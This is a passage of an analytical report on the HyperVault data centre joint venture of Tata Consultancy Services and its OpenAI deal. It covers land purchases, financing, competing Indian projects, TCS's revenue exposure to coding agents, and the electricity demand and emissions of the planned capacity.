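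Other deals show that OpenAI and TCS can each form software partnerships without a data centre deal. OpenAI works on Codex with six of TCS's competitors, and none is known to be leasing OpenAI a data centre. Anthropic agreed to licences and joint sales with TCS without announcing any HyperVault capacity. If OpenAI gave up its 100 megawatts of HyperVault capacity, TCS would still have clients who wanted Codex.

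### Results by December 2026

The joint sales effort has advanced furthest with Codex. In April OpenAI named TCS as one of seven large firms that would help companies adopt it, and included TCS again in a later announcement. Codex use among ChatGPT's business customers had grown sixfold since January, according to The Next Web (2026). TCS has not disclosed how many of its own programmers use Codex or how much it earns from installing it.

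It's also hard to find a joint industry product. TCS has built AI agents for an insurer and a retailer, but it did not attribute either project to OpenAI. The insurer's seven agents, including some for medical and fraud review, work alongside human examiners on injured workers' claims. On the July call, Subramanian said they had cut claim settlement by 40%. The retailer's 70 agents monitor and repair IT systems. In the client examples TCS gave in April and July, the only AI model it named was Google's Gemini, which helped to modernise an airline's crew management software.

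No results seem to have appeared for the certifications or the million young people. TCS said in April that over 270,000 employees had advanced AI skills, but it counts them under its own training system. OpenAI's plans for Indian universities, which are not part of the Tata deal, were more specific. They included more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for institutions such as the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad.

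By early December there was apparently no report that OpenAI had opened the Mumbai and Bengaluru offices it planned for 2026, but it had strengthened its Indian management. In June it hired Prabhjeet Singh, who had run Uber in India, as its first managing director for the country, which is its second-largest market according to *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Hires Uber's Prabhjeet Singh as India MD* (IANS, 2026) reported that Singh would start in September and oversee growth, partnerships and dealings with regulators. In October Vijaye Raji, who heads OpenAI's applications business, was courting Indian developers and companies, according to *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (Business Standard, 2026).

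In July, TCS chief executive K Krithivasan credited HyperVault's partnerships with two very large IT services deals, the most concrete gain TCS has reported. Both were new business for TCS, and they were the first sign of the extra work that Samir Seksaria had predicted a tenant would bring. Krithivasan did not name the clients or the partners.

The deals may have come from HyperVault's suppliers rather than its tenant, OpenAI. ABB, a Swiss engineering group, is one of HyperVault's equipment and engineering partners. Early in 2026 it signed a memorandum with TCS that covered both data centres and IT services, and in July TCS listed a new multi-million-dollar contract with ABB. This evidence is only circumstantial, and "multi-million-dollar" suggests a smaller contract than "very large". But if ABB was one of the two clients, HyperVault can win IT work for TCS without OpenAI.

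At the October results, Krithivasan highlighted deals with the carmaker Porsche and the American retailer Best Buy, according to Prokerala's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). He described them as partnerships in which TCS and its clients build reusable AI platforms. He did not mention OpenAI in that comment.

### Other partners on both sides

TCS's partnership with Anthropic, announced on 11 June, is in several respects more specific than the OpenAI deal. Prokerala's *TCS to empower 50,000 associates with Claude AI* (2026) reports that TCS will create a dedicated business unit for Claude. It also reports that Diligenta, TCS's British life and pensions company, which serves more than 22 million customers, will use Claude to improve customer service. TCS also gets early access to new models, and TCS iON, its education and testing business, will be a training and certification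 partner for Anthropic.

The teams that develop TCS's banking and insurance products will use Claude Code, a direct competitor of Codex. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that TCS would standardise its software development with Codex, unless the standard allows more than one tool.

By July TCS had also become the first global IT services partner of Mistral, a French AI developer. The two companies plan to build custom and "sovereign" models for companies and public bodies. A government that worries about depending on OpenAI could therefore buy an alternative from TCS, even though OpenAI is a customer of TCS's data centre business.

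Krithivasan expects most large companies to use several models, with cheaper ones for simple tasks, and sees helping them choose as a growing business for TCS. Clients would have little use for that advice if TCS sold only OpenAI's models.

OpenAI is not exclusive either. Its Codex partners also include Accenture, Capgemini, CGI, Cognizant, Infosys and PwC, and HCLTech was already a customer. Cognizant (2026) announced in April that it would make Codex a standard tool for its own software engineers, much as OpenAI said TCS would. In October it formed a group of over 25,000 people to bring OpenAI's products to clients, according to Rediff's *Cognizant Forms OpenAI Frontier Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026). TCS promised no comparable group for OpenAI in February. Having OpenAI as a data centre customer has not visibly given TCS better terms than its competitors for selling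 OpenAI's software.

### Coding agents and TCS's own revenue

Codex could reduce TCS's revenue from software work, which TCS hopes to use it to expand. Suppose a client pays $100 million a year for software work and agents reduce the labour needed by 15%. If TCS bills by the hour, its revenue falls to $85 million. If it charges a fixed price, it keeps the savings until the contract comes up for renewal, when the client will probably ask for them. Either way, TCS eventually needs $15 million of new work to keep its revenue at $100 million.

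Krithivasan said in July, much as he had in January, that TCS passes on productivity gains of around 10% to 15%, usually at renewal. He said clients often respond by giving TCS more work, so revenue is "not significantly impacted". When Aggarwal asked how much of the business had already been through such price cuts, Krithivasan said it was difficult to quantify.

Krithivasan's range looks low, since it had not changed after six more months of better coding agents. Abhishek Shindadkar of InCred Capital pointed out that the usual assumption was 3% to 5% a year, which compounds to between 14% and 23% over a five-year contract. That matches or exceeds Krithivasan's range. AI may so far have replaced older sources of efficiency without adding much to them. Or Krithivasan's figure, which he called a rule of thumb, may lag behind what clients will demand at their next renewal.

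TCS's revenue offers another test. It reports AI revenue as an annual rate, which had reached $3.1 billion by the September quarter, according to Business Today's *TCS share price target* (2026). Dividing that rate by four and subtracting it from total revenue gives a rough figure for everything else:

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | AI revenue | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about $7,510 million | $450 million | $7,060 million |
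| March 2026 | $7,621 million | $575 million | $7,046 million |
| June 2026 | $7,624 million | $650 million | $6,974 million |
| September 2026 | $7,642 million | $775 million | $6,867 million |

Total revenue grew by about $130 million over those nine months, while revenue outside AI fell by about $190 million, or 2.7%. Management is therefore right that new work has offset the losses so far, though only narrowly. Krithivasan predicted in April that traditional revenue would taper off slowly and AI revenue would more than make up for it. The calculation is crude because TCS may now label as AI some work it once counted as ordinary software development, which would exaggerate the decline, and because acquisitions and exchange rates also affect the totals.

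The replacement work is also less secure. Krithivasan said many AI projects last only one or two quarters, after which TCS must win new ones, while traditional maintenance contracts bring in steady revenue for years. A long HyperVault lease would restore some of that stability, though $100 million a year would be about 0.3% of TCS's revenue.

Krithivasan disagreed that AI would reduce white-collar employment. He expects programmers to move into jobs such as writing prompts and training and testing models. TCS added 13,537 employees between March and September, an increase of 2.3%, while its quarterly revenue in dollars rose 0.3%, so revenue per employee fell by about 2%. New graduates bring in little revenue at first, so this drop neither supports nor refutes the claimed productivity gains.

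TCS shares had lost 35.7% of their value in 2026 by 8 October. They rose as much as 5.6% the next day, even though analysts complained of weak margins, according to Business Standard's *TCS Q2 review* (2026). The operating margin was 24%, the same as in the June quarter, according to Dhruvaraj's *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026). It had been 25.3% in March, but annual pay rises alone would have lowered it by more than that. In November the broker Kotak Neo saw AI's pressure on TCS's prices easing, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026).

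AI alone cannot explain TCS's slow growth, because its competitors face the same coding agents. At constant exchange rates, TCS's revenue grew by 0.5% in the September quarter, compared with 1.2% at Infosys and 2.3% at HCLTech, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Infosys earned 10.5% of its revenue from AI, about the same share as TCS, but its AI revenue grew by 29% in the quarter, as Gandharv (2026) reported in *Infosys Q2 Earnings*. TCS's AI revenue grew by about 19%. The companies define AI revenue differently, so total revenue growth is the safer comparison. Both competitors sell or use OpenAI's technology without owning a data centre for OpenAI to rent.

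## Land, money and construction since March 2026

In early December 2026, TCS had no finished data centre to rent out. HyperVault had secured or reportedly secured about 550 acres in three states, but apparently nobody had reported construction on any of it.

### Navi Mumbai and Pune

Press reports linked HyperVault to Navi Mumbai, the planned city across the harbour from Mumbai. It would be the conventional choice, because the Mumbai area has more data centres than any other part of India and many undersea cables land there. But TCS does not appear to have announced a plot, a capacity or a date for a Navi Mumbai site.

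HyperVault's firmest land claim is to 88 acres at Bopkhel, a suburb in the north of Pune. The seller is Hemisphere Properties India, a government-controlled company that sells surplus land from VSNL, the old state telecoms monopoly that is now Tata Communications. The first auction of the site ended without a bid on 3 October 2025, according to Hemisphere's stock exchange filing of that day. TCS's board approved the data centre business six days later. HyperVault won a second auction on 12 May 2026 with a bid of Rs 640.50 crore, or about $67 million, according to Investywise's *Hemisphere Properties India Limited Financial Results and Major Land Auction Outcome*. The bid was 7% above the reserve price of Rs 600 crore.

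The Tata Group has an interest in both the buyer and the seller, so Hemisphere's shareholders had to approve the sale in a vote that closed on 29 June. W.Media reported in July that HyperVault had acquired and paid for the land. But Kapoor's *Hemisphere Properties Sells Pune Land for ₹640.50 Crore to Data Center Firm* gives terms that allow 120 days for the first 25% of the price and 300 days for the rest, so HyperVault may not have to pay in full until spring 2027. HyperVault's net worth was Rs 277 crore in the year to March 2026, less than half the price of the land, so it needed more money from its owners or lenders to complete the purchase.

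HyperVault has not disclosed any incentives from Maharashtra, the state that includes Pune. Maharashtra's IT policy offers data centres relief from some duties. However, the district's chief administrator approved the Bopkhel sale on condition that a premium of Rs 130.56 crore was paid, according to an earlier Hemisphere filing. It is unclear whether Hemisphere or HyperVault pays the premium.

### Anakapalli

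In July 2026 the Economic Times reported that TCS had secured 200 acres from the state of Andhra Pradesh as the site of OpenAI's first data centre in India. The land is in Anakapalli, a district next to the port city of Visakhapatnam. W.Media relayed the story but noted that neither company had confirmed what the land was for. *Tata Acquires Land in India for Planned OpenAI Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) also found no confirmation for Anakapalli or Pune, despite its headline.

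The price and terms of the Anakapalli land are not public, but Andhra Pradesh is unusually generous to technology companies. In 2025 it let TCS have about 21 acres in Visakhapatnam for 99 paise, roughly one American cent, to build an office campus. The state also offers incentives under a data centre policy and a separate scheme, the Land Incentive for Tech Hubs. Priyank Kharge, IT minister of the rival state of Karnataka, put the total incentives for Google's nearby project at Rs 22,000 crore, about a quarter of the planned investment. TCS has not disclosed whether HyperVault will get anything similar.

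On 24 November the state's investment board approved another data centre in Anakapalli. Kumar (2026), in *Massive Data Centre Coming Up in AP with ₹47,000 Cr Investment*, identifies the developer as Balewadi Techpark, which plans 720 megawatts at a cost of Rs 47,009 crore. This is probably a separate project from TCS's, although both would occupy 200 acres. Kumar does not mention TCS or OpenAI, and Balewadi Techpark was still asking for land four months after TCS had reportedly received its own.

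### Hyderabad

The Hyderabad campus, at up to 1 gigawatt and Rs 70,000 crore, is HyperVault's largest plan and the only one for which it has published a capacity and a budget. The 264-acre site is in Bharat Future City, a new city that Telangana is developing south of Hyderabad. TCS says the deal grew out of a conversation in Davos in January 2026 between Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, and N Chandrasekaran. The deal was announced about eight months later.

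Deccan Chronicle's *Tatas' HyperVault to build India’s Largest 1GW AI Data Centre in Hyderabad* (2026) called the campus India's largest in its headline. TCS wrote more cautiously that it would be among the largest. Reliance's plans in Gujarat alone are three times the size.

The News Minute's *‘This decade is one of AI’* puts expected employment at around 7,000 direct and indirect jobs, or about Rs 10 crore (more than $1 million) of investment per job. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so many of these jobs are likely to be in temporary construction work or at suppliers. The same sum invested in IT services would bring Telangana far more jobs.

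K Krithivasan, TCS's chief executive, thanked Telangana for its "investment-friendly policies", but neither he nor the state's ministers listed any incentives in TCS's press release. The release also omits the price of the land and the terms on which HyperVault holds it. States often sell land below the market price for such projects, and they can take it back if the developer doesn't build in time. If Telangana set such a deadline, HyperVault may have less freedom to wait for customers than its promise to build in phases implied.

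| Site | Land | Stage reached | Incentives disclosed | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navi Mumbai | None announced | Press reports only | None | None confirmed |
| Bopkhel, Pune | 88 acres | Reported bought, for Rs 640.50 crore | None | None confirmed |
| Anakapalli | 200 acres | Reported allotment by the state | None for this site | Economic Times report, unconfirmed |
| Hyderabad | 264 acres | Land secured; reported memorandum with the state | None | None; no customer named |

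HyperVault appears to have more land than its original target of 1 gigawatt requires. The Hyderabad plan averages 3.8 megawatts per acre, while Google's site near Visakhapatnam, with 1 gigawatt on 601 acres, averages 1.7. At densities in that range, Bopkhel could hold roughly 150 to 330 megawatts and Anakapalli 330 to 760, bringing the total with Hyderabad to 1.5 to 2.1 gigawatts. TCS now describes HyperVault as growing towards "capacity in excess of one gigawatt", but it has not raised the target to around 2 gigawatts.

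The surplus land makes sense because land is a small part of the cost of a data centre. At Bopkhel it would cost Rs 2 crore to Rs 4 crore per megawatt, compared with about Rs 70 crore per megawatt for the finished site in Hyderabad. The surplus lets HyperVault offer a hyperscaler or an AI company a choice of three states, and drop a site where power or permits take too long.

### Which site will serve OpenAI

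Anakapalli is the best guess for the location, based on a single report in The Economic Times. The newspaper correctly reported the partnership in December 2025, but its capacity figure was at least five times what the companies later announced. Its sources may know more about which companies are negotiating than about the terms they will agree.

Hyderabad could also suit OpenAI. TCS wrote that the campus would serve "frontier AI companies and hyperscalers", and OpenAI is the only frontier AI company that has publicly agreed to rent from HyperVault. But TCS did not mention OpenAI in its September announcement, although naming a famous tenant would have made the announcement more credible. The omission suggests that OpenAI's first phase is going elsewhere, that the companies had not decided, or that OpenAI did not want to be named.

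Bopkhel has the advantage of a documented purchase, and even at the lower density it has room for OpenAI's 100 megawatts, but no report assigns it to OpenAI. If OpenAI expands, the companies could also split the capacity between sites, because inference does not need all the chips in one place.

### When the first building could open

*AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026) gives 2 June 2028 as the target date for inaugurating the campus. The date is plausible for a ceremony because it is the anniversary of Telangana's founding, but TCS did not publish it, and Hart's article is a weak source. For example, it converts Rs 70,000 crore into $8.2 billion, using an outdated exchange rate that is off by about 10 rupees to the dollar.

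At HyperVault's stated pace of 18 months per building, construction that began in September 2026 would end in March 2028, three months before Hart's date. The two dates roughly agree for the first phase, but they cannot both apply to the whole gigawatt. TCS originally planned to take five to seven years from October 2025, finishing between 2030 and 2032, and the phases in Hyderabad depend on customers who may not have signed yet. HyperVault will probably finish the first hall in 2028 and the full campus, if it builds all of it, in the 2030s.

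OpenAI's building could open sooner if it is on another site. If HyperVault had started construction at Anakapalli or Bopkhel in July 2026, an 18-month build would finish in January 2028. Without a construction start date, all these dates are the earliest possible.

Even the slower end of TCS's schedule is ambitious for India. Building one gigawatt in five to seven years means adding 140 to 200 megawatts a year. India added 260 megawatts in 2025, according to the property consultancy CBRE, cited by W.Media. HyperVault, which has never opened a data centre, would have to build more than half that much every year.

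### Paying for a gigawatt

The Hyderabad budget is Rs 70 crore ($7.4 million) per megawatt, which is 14% higher in dollars than TCS's first plan. The increase in rupees is larger because the rupee has fallen.

TCS and TPG's Rs 18,000 crore would pay for 26% of the Rs 70,000 crore campus. The remaining Rs 52,000 crore is about $5.5 billion, more than the $4 billion to $5 billion of debt that TPG's lawyers estimated for the whole of HyperVault in 2025. The gap is larger still because the Rs 18,000 crore also has to cover Bopkhel and anything HyperVault builds in Anakapalli. TCS wrote that HyperVault "and its partners" would invest the money, and those partners could include a new investor or customers who pay part of the cost in advance. Krithivasan ruled out another equity partner in November 2025, but the plan was much cheaper then.

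The gap matters less for the first phase, OpenAI's 100-megawatt building, which would cost Rs 7,000 crore at the Hyderabad rate. TCS and TPG have agreed to invest enough to build about 250 megawatts, so they could pay for OpenAI's building without borrowing. They would rather borrow most of the money, to raise the return on their own. HyperVault does not appear to have announced any loans or bonds by early December.

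A lender would start from the rent. Suppose a 100-megawatt building earns 15% of its cost each year after running expenses, or Rs 1,050 crore. Banks want that income to exceed the yearly loan payment by a margin, here an illustrative 30%, so the payment can be at most Rs 808 crore. At 9% interest, and if the bank insists on full repayment before the lease ends, the length of the lease determines the size of the loan:

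- A ten-year lease supports a loan of about Rs 5,200 crore, or 74% of the building's cost.
- A five-year lease supports about Rs 3,100 crore, or 45%.

The length of OpenAI's lease is not public. If it is ten years, HyperVault could borrow as much as the Hyderabad plan requires. If it is five, the owners would have to put in more than twice as much of their own money for each building, and their Rs 18,000 crore would pay for only about 470 megawatts.

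Lenders also value a lease with Microsoft, which has the highest possible credit rating, more than an identical lease with a company that still loses money. Other landlords have solved this problem with guarantees. In 2025 Google promised to cover about $3.2 billion of lease payments by Fluidstack, a small cloud company, so that Fluidstack's landlord, TeraWulf, could borrow to build. TCS could likewise guarantee HyperVault's loans. HyperVault would borrow at lower interest rates, but TCS's shareholders would be exposed to far more than the Rs 9,180 crore they expect to risk.

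TCS can easily afford the equity. It made a profit of Rs 13,884 crore on revenue of Rs 73,188 crore in the quarter to September 2026, according to Business Standard's *TCS Q2 results* (2026), so its whole share of the investment is about two thirds of one quarter's profit. Paying the remaining Rs 52,000 crore alone would be harder, because that is almost a full year's profit, most of which TCS normally returns to its shareholders.

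Those shareholders include Tata Sons, which owns more than 70% of TCS and depends on its dividends. By October 2026 a dispute had broken out on Tata Sons' board. Business Standard's *No impact of Tata Sons board tussle on TCS* (2026) reports that Aarthi Subramanian, TCS's chief operating officer, said the dispute had no impact on TCS. That may well be true of the daily business, but a capital project that started with the Tata Sons chairman in Davos is more exposed to a change in Tata Sons' leadership than a software contract is.

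### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent about $8 billion more cash than it took in. Its accounting losses were larger. Microsoft's accounts for the quarter to September 2025 implied that OpenAI had lost around $10 billion or more in those three months alone. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month and had raised $122 billion from investors.

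OpenAI's commitments are much larger than its revenue. In November 2025 Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI reportedly gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion for computing by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, and the first may have included options that OpenAI left out of the second. Even $600 billion is well over $100 billion a year, several times OpenAI's revenue in the spring of 2026. OpenAI can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing very fast or investors keep supplying the difference.

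Rent of $100 million a year for HyperVault's first phase would be 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue at the March rate, so OpenAI can afford it. The chips are a bigger decision. If OpenAI has to buy about $3 billion of hardware for the site, it will compare India with every other place where it could install the same processors, and a site with a delayed grid connection will lose out. HyperVault is therefore more likely to suffer from a change in OpenAI's priorities than from OpenAI running out of money, unless AI funding collapses generally, in which case OpenAI would cut its smallest and least advanced projects first.

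### Who loses if OpenAI stops at 100 megawatts or leaves

If OpenAI takes only the first phase, HyperVault would have a full building and a lot of spare land. It would lose some economies of scale, especially if it had already paid for a substation sized for later phases. The state would lose more relative to what it expected, since it set aside land for a gigawatt and would get a tenth of the investment. Phased building therefore suits HyperVault well, because it can stop after any phase, while the state has already given up other uses of the land.

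A withdrawal after HyperVault has borrowed and built is far more expensive. In the example above, a loan of Rs 5,200 crore over ten years costs about Rs 810 crore a year:

| Situation | Income after running costs (Rs crore a year) | Loan payment | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays in full | 1,050 | 810 | 240 |
| A new tenant pays, with income 30% lower | 735 | 810 | −75 |
| The building is empty | 0 | 810 | −810 |

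If the building stood empty for a year, it would cost the owners 45% of the Rs 1,800 crore they had put into it. They could refuse to pay and let the lenders take the building, and the lenders would then lose whatever they could not recover by selling or re-leasing it. TPG holds mostly preference shares, so TCS would probably lose money before TPG does.

Such a loss would be disastrous for HyperVault, because OpenAI is its only publicly known customer, but merely embarrassing for TCS. A year with the building empty would cost TCS about Rs 410 crore for its 51% share, or 3% of its profit in the September quarter. HyperVault putting up four or five buildings for OpenAI would be a bigger concern for TCS's investors than OpenAI leaving one.

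How much of this falls on OpenAI depends on terms the companies have not disclosed. A high minimum payment in the lease or a large deposit would make OpenAI cover most of the remaining rent. The owner of the chips has a separate risk, because it would have to move them or find another user for them on site. If HyperVault or TCS bought the hardware to help OpenAI qualify for the tax exemption, the amount at stake in one 100-megawatt building would rise from about $700 million to well over $3 billion.

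### Finding another tenant

Relatively few companies could use HyperVault's halls, because an ordinary business with air-cooled servers doesn't need space designed for such dense racks. HyperVault could divide the halls and install air cooling, but it would then be renting out expensive equipment at the price of a simpler building. The realistic replacements for OpenAI are other AI developers, hyperscalers and the cloud companies that rent chips to them. Microsoft's move into Narvik after OpenAI failed to sign shows that such replacements exist.

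Even an AI tenant may need changes to the hall. AMD's Helios system, for which HyperVault is preparing, uses a double-width rack, so a hall laid out for it may not suit Nvidia's standard racks. Nvidia has also announced that it will move to 800-volt direct current from 2027, which needs different power equipment. A hall finished in 2028 for hardware chosen in 2026 could therefore need refitting before anyone has used it. The land, the grid connection and the main transformers would keep most of their value, though, and the next tenant may want the connection most if power is scarce.

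### Rival projects

A tenant that leaves HyperVault will have plenty of alternatives, many of them around Visakhapatnam. The largest is Google's 1-gigawatt AI data centre. In December 2025, Andhra Pradesh allotted 480 acres for the Rs 87,500 crore project to Adani Infra, a partner of Google's local affiliate (Telangana Today, *Andhra govt allots 480 acres for Adani-Google AI data Centre in Visakhapatnam*, 2025). By February 2026, the state had raised the allotment to 601.4 acres and the investment had reached nearly Rs 90,000 crore (Devi, *Andhra Pradesh Approves 600+ Acres for Google AI Data Center Development*, 2026).

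Sify, an Indian data centre company, plans to build 500 megawatts in Visakhapatnam for Rs 15,266 crore and received more land there in the summer, according to w.media's *Andhra Pradesh allocates extra 25-acres for Sify’s 500 MW DC* (2026). Its planned cost of about Rs 31 crore per megawatt is less than half of HyperVault's in Hyderabad. Either Sify's budget leaves out some costs or its buildings are much simpler. In August, Andhra Pradesh also approved the Rs 31,387-crore AM AI Factory project, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). Digital Connexion, a venture of Reliance, Brookfield and Digital Realty, announced another gigawatt of capacity in the city in November 2025.

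| Project | Place | Capacity | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Adani | Visakhapatnam and Anakapalli | 1 GW | Nearly Rs 90,000 crore |
| Digital Connexion | Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | $11 billion |
| Balewadi Techpark | Anakapalli | 720 MW | Rs 47,009 crore |
| Sify | Visakhapatnam | 500 MW | Rs 15,266 crore |
| HyperVault | Hyderabad | Up to 1 GW | Up to Rs 70,000 crore |

The four Andhra projects in the table, all planned for one part of the state, total 3.2 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than all of India had in mid-2026, which KPMG put at about 1.9 gigawatts.

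Developers will not build all of it. Andhra Pradesh's figures, which Kumar reports, give a rough idea of how much goes ahead. Companies have proposed investments of Rs 32.5 lakh crore there since 2024 (a lakh crore is a trillion rupees). The state's investment board has approved projects worth Rs 15.37 lakh crore. Projects worth Rs 7.30 lakh crore, or 22% of the value proposed, have reached the "grounding" stage, when work begins. These figures cover every industry. The share should rise because many proposals are recent, but the state government is also likely to count generously to look successful.

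Elsewhere in India, Reliance said in February 2026 that it would invest $110 billion in AI and data centres over seven years, and that more than 120 megawatts at its site in Jamnagar, Gujarat, would start up in the second half of the year. Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Both groups own power plants and, unlike HyperVault, have built on this scale before. HCLTech, TCS's direct competitor in IT services, has also changed its mind about owning data centres. It plans a $4.4 billion AI data centre in the eastern state of Odisha with the state government and Sarvam, a start-up building an Indian language model (Hsiao, 2026, *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center*). The project could offer public bodies an Indian model hosted in an Indian company's data centre.

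Google's project also hurts HyperVault because Google is the kind of customer HyperVault hopes to attract, and it has chosen to build with Adani instead. Each hyperscaler that does this removes demand from the colocation market, even if total demand grows as fast as TCS predicts.

### How much HyperVault is likely to build

Optimists can point out that HyperVault needs only a small share of a fast-growing market. KPMG expects India's share of the world data centre market to rise from 2–3% to about 5% by the year to March 2030. HyperVault also has a rich parent company, cheap land in several states and a first customer that most developers would want. If OpenAI's building opens on time, banks and hyperscalers will have seen that HyperVault can deliver, which should make the second lease easier to win than the first.

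Sceptics can argue that the plan has grown faster than the evidence for it. Between February and December, HyperVault added three sites and a Rs 70,000 crore budget, but it did not announce a second tenant, a loan or the start of construction. A developer that builds in response to demand should show that demand before it expands its plans. Customers large enough to fill a gigawatt can also build their own data centres, or use competing offers from Reliance, Adani and HyperVault to push prices down until little profit is left.

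The sceptics have the better argument about the full gigawatt, but not about the first 100 to 200 megawatts. TCS and TPG can pay for that much without borrowing, and OpenAI can easily afford the rent. Beyond about 250 megawatts, HyperVault needs outside funding, and it will probably get good terms only with a long lease from OpenAI or a second large tenant. A bank that lends against OpenAI's rent will have read the contract, so the first big loan will be better evidence of what OpenAI has promised than another land announcement.

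## How much electricity the capacity will need and where it could come from

OpenAI's first 100 megawatts of capacity would use about as much electricity as a million Indian homes. HyperVault promises green power, but neither HyperVault nor its sister company Tata Power appears to have announced a supply contract for it.

### From megawatts to yearly use

A 100-megawatt load running constantly uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If the 100 megawatts covers only IT equipment, cooling and other equipment would add to that. On the October 2025 investor call, Deepesh Kiran Nanda, now HyperVault's chief executive, expected a PUE (total electricity use divided by IT use) of 1.25 to 1.3, and put India's air-cooled data centres at 1.45 to 1.6 (TCS). The site would use 1,139 gigawatt-hours a year at a PUE of 1.3 and about 1,400 at 1.6.

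Computers rarely run at full power all year. The brokerage report PL Research's *AI Infra* (2026) assumes 70% utilisation for Indian data centres.

| Gigawatt-hours a year | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity covers the whole site, always full | 876 | 8,760 |
| Capacity is IT load, PUE 1.3, always full | 1,139 | 11,388 |
| Capacity covers the whole site, 70% used | 613 | 6,132 |
| Capacity is IT load, PUE 1.3, 70% used | 797 | 7,972 |

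The last row is slightly too low because transformers and pumps use some power even when the computers are idle. OpenAI will probably exceed 70%, since whoever spends about $3 billion on chips will want to keep them in use. The calculations below therefore use 1,139 gigawatt-hours, a high but not extreme estimate.

India uses roughly 1,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours). The first phase would add less than 0.1% to that, and the full gigawatt about 0.7%. An average Indian household uses around 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year, so the first phase would use as much electricity as about 950,000 households, and the full gigawatt as much as about 9.5 million.

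The load looks much larger next to a single state's consumption. This table uses the earlier estimates of how much capacity HyperVault's land could hold, and assumes that every site is full:

| Site | Possible capacity | Yearly use | State's present yearly use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad, Telangana | 1 GW | 11.4 TWh | roughly 90 TWh | 13% |
| Anakapalli, Andhra Pradesh | 330–760 MW | 3.8–8.7 TWh | roughly 80 TWh | 5–11% |
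| Bopkhel, Maharashtra | 150–330 MW | 1.7–3.8 TWh | roughly 200 TWh | 1–2% |

Andhra Pradesh faces the greatest strain, because HyperVault's rivals plan 3.2 gigawatts of capacity around Visakhapatnam. On the same assumptions, that capacity would use about 36 terawatt-hours a year, nearly half of what the whole state uses now.

### Emissions from grid power

The Central Electricity Authority's *CO2 Baseline Database for the Indian Power Sector* (2024) puts average emissions for 2023-24 at 0.727 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A typical Indian coal plant emits a little under one tonne per megawatt-hour, so about three quarters of the electricity came from coal. The average has probably fallen somewhat since, as solar capacity has grown.

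1,139,000 megawatt-hours × 0.727 = 828,000 tonnes a year

The full gigawatt would emit 8.3 million tonnes. At 70% utilisation, the figures fall to 580,000 tonnes and 5.8 million.

An average emission factor spreads the emissions of all power stations across all users. The emissions added by a new user depend on which plants increase their output or get built in response, and the authority publishes separate factors to estimate them. Its build margin, which covers recently added plants, was 0.552 tonnes per megawatt-hour in 2023-24, and its combined margin was 0.757, according to Saur Energy's *CEA's CO2 Baseline Database*. The combined margin averages the build margin and the factor for existing plants that can adjust their output, so those existing plants must emit about 0.96 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the rate for coal power alone.

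On the combined margin, the first phase would add 862,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If existing plants supplied all of its electricity, the increase would be about 1.1 million tonnes. If the first phase led only to new plants like those India has recently built, the increase would be 629,000 tonnes. HyperVault's effect on emissions therefore depends heavily on whether new clean plants open along with it.

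### Yearly and hourly matching

A company can call itself fully renewable if it buys as much clean electricity over a year as it uses, even if it does not run on clean electricity at every hour.

If HyperVault's site drew a steady 130 megawatts and bought solar power equal to its yearly use, it would need about 520 megawatts of panels, because a solar farm in a sunny part of India produces about 25% of its theoretical maximum. The panels would cover the whole load for roughly nine hours a day, with a large surplus around noon. For the other fifteen hours, the site would draw power from other generators through the grid. This would total about 712 gigawatt-hours a year, and the site would send the same amount of surplus solar power to other users.

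| Supply | First phase, yearly match | First phase, hour by hour | 1 GW, hour by hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 0.83 million tonnes | 0.83 million tonnes | 8.3 million tonnes |
| Solar equal to yearly use | 0 | 0.52 million | 5.2 million |
| Solar, wind and storage that cover 80% of the load as it occurs, with extra purchases for the rest | 0 | 0.17 million | 1.7 million |

The hourly figures use the average grid factor, which is too low for the night, when there is no solar power on the grid. Defenders of yearly matching say the daytime surplus replaces coal power elsewhere, which is true when coal plants can reduce their output. When they can't, or when transmission lines are full, grid operators order solar and wind farms to cut theirs. In Tata Power's *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Sanjeev Churiwala put these losses at roughly 5% for the industry in the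 quarter to June 2026. Additional surplus solar power at noon would be the most likely to be wasted.

Running the first phase on batteries alone for those fifteen hours would require about 2 gigawatt-hours of storage. At an illustrative $120 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost about $240 million, a third of the price of the building, and they still wouldn't cover several cloudy days in the monsoon. Wind helps because much of India's wind power comes at night and during the monsoon months.

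### How an Indian data centre buys green power

An Indian data centre can take whatever power its local utility delivers or arrange its own supply. The prices here are approximate and date from 2025.

| Method | What the buyer gets | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase ("open access") | Electricity from a named plant, delivered over the public grid | Solar costs about Rs 2.5 per kilowatt-hour at the plant, plus grid charges and state surcharges |
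| Part-ownership ("group captive") | The same, without the main state surcharge | The plant's users must own at least 26% of it and use at least 51% of its power |
| Firm renewable supply | Solar, wind and storage combined to meet an agreed schedule | About Rs 4–5 per kilowatt-hour at the plant, plus delivery |
| Certificates | The right to count a megawatt-hour that someone else generated and used | About Rs 350 per megawatt-hour, on top of the ordinary electricity bill |

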